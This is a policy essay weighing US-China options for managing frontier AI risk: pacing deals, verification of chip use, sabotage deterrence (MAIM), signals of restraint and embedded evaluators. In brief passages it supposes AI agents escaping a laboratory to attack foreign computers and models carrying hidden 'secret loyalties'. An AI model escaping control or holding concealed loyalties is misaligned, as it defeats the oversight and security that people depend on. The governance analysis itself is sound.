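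Negotiators discussed AI alongside trade shortly before Xi's September visit (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the summit, the governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) had called for the talks to also consider slowing development.

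In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. There seems to be no public report of a formal session there.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. China's account of the meeting didn't mention chips, although the US rule on remote access was three days old and Beijing had threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

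| Announced | What the two sides agreed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents count and how the channel would work |
| September, Washington | A dialogue on AI, due by November | Whether a formal session has taken place |
| November, after Shenzhen | Humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI | How to define or check this |
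| November, after Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" | Their content and timetable |

The military agreement is known only from Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the idea but wants clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands. Without them, commanders under pressure could approve whatever the machine recommended and still comply with the agreement.

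An incident channel could still be very useful. If a group of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. The channel would also give officials practice in exchanging sensitive information, which any larger deal would require. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but nothing they had agreed by then would narrow the gap.

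### Trading throttling for pacing

Goldstein and Salib base their October 2026 proposal on the view that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to secure a mutual deal by threatening to hold back China's AI development. The obvious way to do so is to restrict China's access to chips, rented compute and chipmaking machines. Under the deal, both countries would limit the pace of frontier development, and the United States would not use its full power to slow China.

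An invented example shows when the threat might work. Suppose that racing is worth 60 to China without American restrictions and 30 under heavy ones. A pacing deal is worth 50 if Washington keeps its promise, but only 10 if China slows down and Washington restricts it anyway. Without the threat, China prefers to race. With the threat, it should accept the deal if it thinks Washington is more than 50% likely to keep its promise. China therefore has to believe both that Washington will impose restrictions if China refuses the deal and that it won't if China agrees.

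The November rule makes the American threat easier to believe. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large Chinese technology companies, fell 13% in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. But Washington didn't offer to drop the rule in return for Chinese limits. And if Congress writes export controls into law, the threat will become more believable but the promise to lift them less so, because a president won't be able to lift them alone.

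The terms of the pacing deal matter just as much. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries agree to work at half speed. The difference between their models stays the same, but China needs 12 months to reach today's American level. An equal speed limit would keep China second. If the two countries agreed on a maximum capability instead, the United States would reach it first and wait, and China would eventually catch up. Such a cap fits Goldstein and Salib's view of what China would accept, and it resembles the 1987 missile treaty, which gave both sides the same end point. It would also require Trump to let China close a lead he has promised to keep.

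Even then, the countries would have equal models but very unequal numbers of chips to run them on. Goldstein and Salib's earlier proposal for a joint laboratory was meant to solve this by splitting inference compute. Under pacing, the United States would give up much less, so it is easier to imagine an American president agreeing to it, but China would also get less protection against domination.

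The threat is in some tension with their warning about preventive war. Heavy throttling would widen the gap, and if China expected to fall permanently behind, it might consider sabotage instead of a deal. The threat is safer if Washington makes it while the gap is small, explains exactly how China can avoid the throttling, and increases the pressure gradually.

Washington may not need an agreement as urgently as Goldstein and Salib suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too. But China would then get some of the safety benefits of American caution without an agreement, and would have less reason to sign one.

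### Could either side catch the other cheating?

NIPP says that treating AI like a class of weapons, which inspectors can count and limit, is a category error. AI is a general-purpose technology, and the same data centre can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors could still count chips, which are made in a few factories, but they would find it much harder to tell what the chips were being used for. In much of modern training, a model attempts problems repeatedly, which can look a lot like ordinary use.

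A small error in counting chips could hide a large project. Two per cent of China's estimated 4.6 million H100-equivalents is 92,000. In 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, these could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 14 times as many as the largest known Chinese training run used. If the United States has 16 times as much compute as China, 2% of its total is nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, almost a third of China's total. Beijing would therefore need much more precise inspections of American data centres than Washington would need of Chinese ones.

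A pacing deal is especially vulnerable to small secret projects because everyone else is moving slowly. Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed, but one secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month of progress every month. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project each month, they will find it after ten months on average, by which time it has gained five months. That would nearly close China's present gap if China cheated, or nearly double it if the other country did. A real secret project would probably have fewer chips and progress more slowly, but it could do great damage if it achieved recursive self-improvement first.

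The joint laboratory would be harder for a secret project to overtake, because it would run at full speed with the world's largest stock of chips. Inspectors could therefore miss many small projects without endangering the deal.

Hidden models would threaten both plans. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for months before the public had anything comparable, so China couldn't judge the American starting point from released products. Under a pacing deal, each developer would have to declare its best internal models, and inspectors would have to check the declarations. A joint laboratory would need the same checks, since a company could contribute its second-best model and keep the best for itself. Evaluators working inside the companies could help, but Beijing would probably want to choose some of them.

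A joint laboratory would also leave China with more than a pacing deal would if it collapsed. China would keep the American methods its researchers had learned and copies of any models it held, whereas after a pacing deal each country would keep only its own models and methods, and Washington could restrict China again. This makes the laboratory more convincing to Beijing than any promise, but it is also Washington's main reason to refuse.

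Both governments would need a way to punish cheating. Washington could cut off China's supply of chips, and Beijing could restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many advanced products depend on. Trump backed down after China's retaliation in the 2025 trade war, and American officials were still asking for normal rare earth shipments in September 2026. These threats could hold a deal together for a few years, but they would weaken as China learned to make better chips and the United States found other sources of rare earths.

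## Can the same dangers be reduced without equalising?

Most alternatives to equalising leave the leader ahead and try to stop it from abusing its lead. They are easier to agree on than sharing, because nobody has to hand over a frontier model or half of its chips. But a measure that reduces one danger may not reduce the others. For example, reassuring a rival may do nothing to prevent a coup, and restraining a company may not make its models any harder to steal.

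### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think any great power would try to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent domination. In 2025 they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a system of deterrence based on this threat of sabotage.

Under MAIM, each government watches the other's AI projects. If it sees one that threatens its survival, it starts with covert interference, moves on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attacks data centres. If both governments expect this, neither should think a bid for dominance is worth making. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests fully automated AI research as a trigger for this response. It also recommends that governments discuss the triggers and the steps of escalation in advance, and eventually accept inspections.

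The plan works only if each government notices a dangerous project in time and can stop it without starting a wider war, and critics doubt that either condition would hold.

Chips and data centres are fairly easy to see, but better algorithms aren't. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. It is also hard to tell how much research AI is doing by itself. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this share grows gradually. The relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who work with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They were testing public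 models, whereas a foreign intelligence agency would have to judge secret ones.

Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose one in 100 suspicious projects is a real bid for dominance, and analysts recognise 90% of real bids but also mistake 10% of harmless projects for one. For every 100 projects, they would raise about 11 alarms, and about 10 would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also think vague thresholds can deter and mild sabotage can itself serve as a warning.

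Sabotage also might not stop a determined country. Developers can restart training from a saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other constantly, but both continued at a slower pace. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. If sabotage only delays a project, a government may have to threaten much broader attacks, which are more likely to lead to war.

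Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a project, because a country that feared sabotage would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the most threatening kinds of research. This argument is more convincing than the claim that sabotage could block superintelligence altogether.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence has a feature that MAIM lacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses it in a formula. Let *V* be what a country would gain from a successful nuclear first strike, π the chance of success, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of trying. Striking first is worthwhile only if

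*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If π is 0.1 and *I* is 1, the gain has to be more than 100 when *D* is 10, and more than 910 when *D* is 100. So the worse the retaliation, the safer it is for each side to wait. The paper argues that waiting is dangerous in an AI race, because the loser can't retaliate and also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by stopping projects early, and say it doesn't need retaliation. But MAIM then needs much better intelligence-gathering, because a government has to act before it has been attacked.

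MAIM could also make proliferation worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that laboratories would need enough security to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not so much that rival governments couldn't see or sabotage their progress. This balance is hard to strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left.

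MIRI would set the limits much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or at gathering large amounts of compute in data centres. Governments could monitor these activities more easily and would have longer to respond, but they would have to give up some of AI's other benefits for longer.

### Making a promise of restraint believable

The United States could instead keep its lead and try to convince China that it will never use that lead to threaten China's survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest discuss two reasons why China might not believe this. AI could make the United States so powerful that consequences it cares about today, such as a bad reputation, would no longer matter to it. American intentions could also change, either because new leaders take office or because the prospect of dominance changes what current leaders want.

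A promise is more believable if it costs something, but the timing of the cost matters.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Domination may be worth more than its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making models obey published rules | It has already paid, so it has no new reason to hold back |
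| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that research for years | It pays the same whether or not it keeps its promise |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Chips held by another country | Domination may be worth more than the chips |

Suppose that dominating China is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. If the penalty for breaking a promise is 20, the aggressive government can make the promise, break it once it is strong enough, and gain 80. The penalty has to be at least 100 to make domination unprofitable. Spending money in advance doesn't help, because a government that has already spent 200 still gains 100 by dominating. In the paper's basic model, even a large enough penalty doesn't reveal which kind of government China is dealing with, since both kinds would accept it to avoid a war.

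Most measures that Washington could take soon would require far less than that. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But training doesn't make models follow such rules reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo it. The Pentagon could adopt a policy of never striking first with AI-derived weapons, or share information about its most secret ones with more than a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest warn that such steps might also lead China to think the weapons are nearly ready.

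They consider three stronger ideas, all of which they call speculative:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- Engineers could build weapons that work only after an enemy attack, or that disable themselves over certain territory.
- An American first strike could automatically shut down important American systems, such as military data centres.

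The chips are the most practical of the three ideas, because the United States could go on using them as long as it kept its promise. To take them back by force, it would have to attack two countries at once. All three require China to be confident that the United States has no hidden models or weapons outside the arrangement. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to any of them today.

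Weaker signals could still prevent a war if China is unsure what will happen. Suppose that China would lose 100 if it were dominated and 15 if it fought a preventive war. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it to dominate China. China's expected loss from waiting is 18, so it attacks. If American signals lower the chance of domination in that last step to 40%, the expected loss falls to 12 and China waits. Restraint is therefore most useful early on, while China is still unsure. It would be much less reassuring if the United States were plainly about to gain a decisive advantage.

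### Preparing to survive an attack

Mazarr, of the think tank RAND, doubts that there will be a single moment when one country becomes dominant, and expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, in some fields long before others. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improves its intelligence gathering, avoids falling far behind, and protects its AI industry and the rest of society from attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly argues that the United States should be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to advanced AI, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. RAND has also suggested that countries or companies that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they coped better with AI accidents and attacks.

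Mazarr's plan conflicts directly with MAIM. He wants to hide, disperse and defend AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid drastic hardening, because it can look like preparing to seek dominance. If AI advances gradually, Mazarr's plan seems safer, since a rival has little to fear from a well-defended data centre. If one project could produce a decisive advantage within months, a rival that can't disrupt it quietly may have to choose between giving in and using missiles.

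Protecting ordinary computer systems is less controversial, and it helps whether the attacker is a government, a criminal or an AI that has escaped control. The Stimson Center notes that models like Mythos can find software flaws faster than many organisations can repair them, and it favours spending on repairs over ever tighter restrictions on access. However, the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the main US civilian cybersecurity agency by $700 million for 2027.

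### Can outsiders check a leading company?

A second American developer would make it harder for one company to dominate, but wouldn't reveal what either company was hiding. Embedded evaluators might uncover it, because they work inside the company and can examine its training process as well as its finished models. They could discover a powerful unreleased model or signs that a model has a secret loyalty.

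Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team received company laptops, office space and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

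OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

These arrangements are voluntary, and some evaluators have financial ties to the company they assess. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

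Karpf thinks independent evaluators will struggle even without such ties. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Karpf also points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn much less for similar work may hope to be hired by the company they are checking.

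His objection is a good reason to require embedded evaluation by law. It doesn't show that voluntary evaluation is useless, especially if evaluators can publish unfavourable findings. A company planning to seize power could cancel their access, but doing so would itself be a public warning.

Evaluators can't stop a government from misusing a company's models, so the government needs limits too. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force, mainly as a signal to China, but this would also restrain a president. Current law requires the president to end hostilities within 60 days if Congress hasn't approved them, but in 2011 the government argued that the limit didn't apply to its air strikes in Libya because they weren't "hostilities".

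AI could make such gaps larger. A war powers bill introduced in 2014 would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-directed first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. For covert action, the president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances can notify only the "Gang of Eight", a small group of congressional leaders. Patell and Guest suggest setting firm deadlines and notifying more committees.

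These laws would apply only to force used abroad. They wouldn't stop a president from replacing American officials with obedient AI systems. Preventing that would require separate rules on who can give those systems orders and who can inspect them. All these rules would need to be in place early, because a leader who already had an obedient army could ignore Congress.

### Access for allies and middle powers

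Countries such as Britain, Germany and Japan also have reason to worry about depending on a few American companies. After the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Stimson Center warned that such countries might turn to Chinese AI. The United States therefore has its own reasons to offer its allies something more dependable.

The least risky offer would be early access for agencies that defend important computer systems, with a guarantee that Washington would not end it without notice. A stronger offer would put American models inside the allied country, on the secured chips that Aarne and Petrie describe, so that its government could keep using the models during a dispute with Washington. If the United States also stored its own chips abroad as a guarantee of restraint, the countries holding them would gain some leverage over it.

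Open-weight models are the cheapest option for poorer countries, which can adapt them to local languages and needs. They also help criminals, so offering them makes most sense when the models are useful but well behind the frontier.

Wider access would make the United States less able to dominate its allies, but would do little to reassure China. Beijing might even see a group of well-equipped American allies as a greater threat. Each country that held a powerful model would also be another place to steal it from, unless the secured hardware worked.

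### Sharing what AI produces

A leader could also share the products of AI without sharing the AI. If a model designs a new malaria drug, the leader can give away the drug or its formula and keep the model, which might be able to design a poison too. The leader could also pay other countries part of the income from AI.

MIRI suggests studying whether offers of shared benefits could make threats more effective, by giving a rival something to gain from holding back. In the invented example above, China expected to lose 18 by waiting and 15 by going to war. If it also expected to gain 5 in shared benefits by waiting, its loss from waiting would fall to 13, and it would have no reason to attack even if American intentions looked no better.

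However, a promise to share future wealth has the same weakness as a promise not to dominate, because the leader may no longer need to keep it. Regular payments starting now would be more convincing. A fixed sum that looks generous today could be trivial after years of AI-driven growth, so a percentage of income would be better.

It is also hard to separate AI's benefits from its dangerous capabilities. Patell and Guest point out that AI that is good at research in general can contribute to new weapons even if its developer has removed obviously dangerous skills. Finished medicines are therefore much safer to share than a research model, but they leave other countries dependent on whatever the leader chooses to make. Giving those countries money would let them choose for themselves, but they could spend it on weapons.

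### What would equalising add?

The alternatives affect the three main dangers very differently.

| Measure | Concentrated power | Preventive attack | Spread of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | May deter a bid for world domination, but not a coup at home | Could limit a conflict to sabotage, or start a war by mistake | May require weaker security |
| Signals of restraint | Little effect at home unless they limit the president | Help most while the rival is unsure | Almost no effect |
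| Resilience | Little effect on a coup | Helps if AI advances gradually | Limits the damage |
| Embedded evaluators | Could expose hidden models and loyalties | Could correct exaggerated fears | Could expose poor security |
| Access for allies | Reduces one country's hold over others | Little effect, or makes the rival more afraid | Adds places to steal from |
| Shared benefits | Little effect | Make waiting more attractive | Little risk if limited to finished products |
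| Equal models and compute | Protects other countries more than citizens | Removes much of the motive while it lasts | Adds at least one holder |

Equalising helps most, and restraint least, when a rival is nearly certain that the leading country will gain a decisive advantage and use it. A country with equally good models and enough compute to run them doesn't have to trust the leading country's promises or know what that country's next president will want. Threats of sabotage don't require that trust either, but they could lead to the war they are meant to prevent.

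Partial equalising can have some of this effect. Mazarr's plan relies partly on the United States not falling decisively behind, and China would presumably want the same protection. If China could get it through its own research, the United States wouldn't need to share anything. Otherwise, resilience and signals of restraint might not be enough to reassure China, and some access to American models or compute could help. That access wouldn't help prevent an American president or company from seizing power at home.
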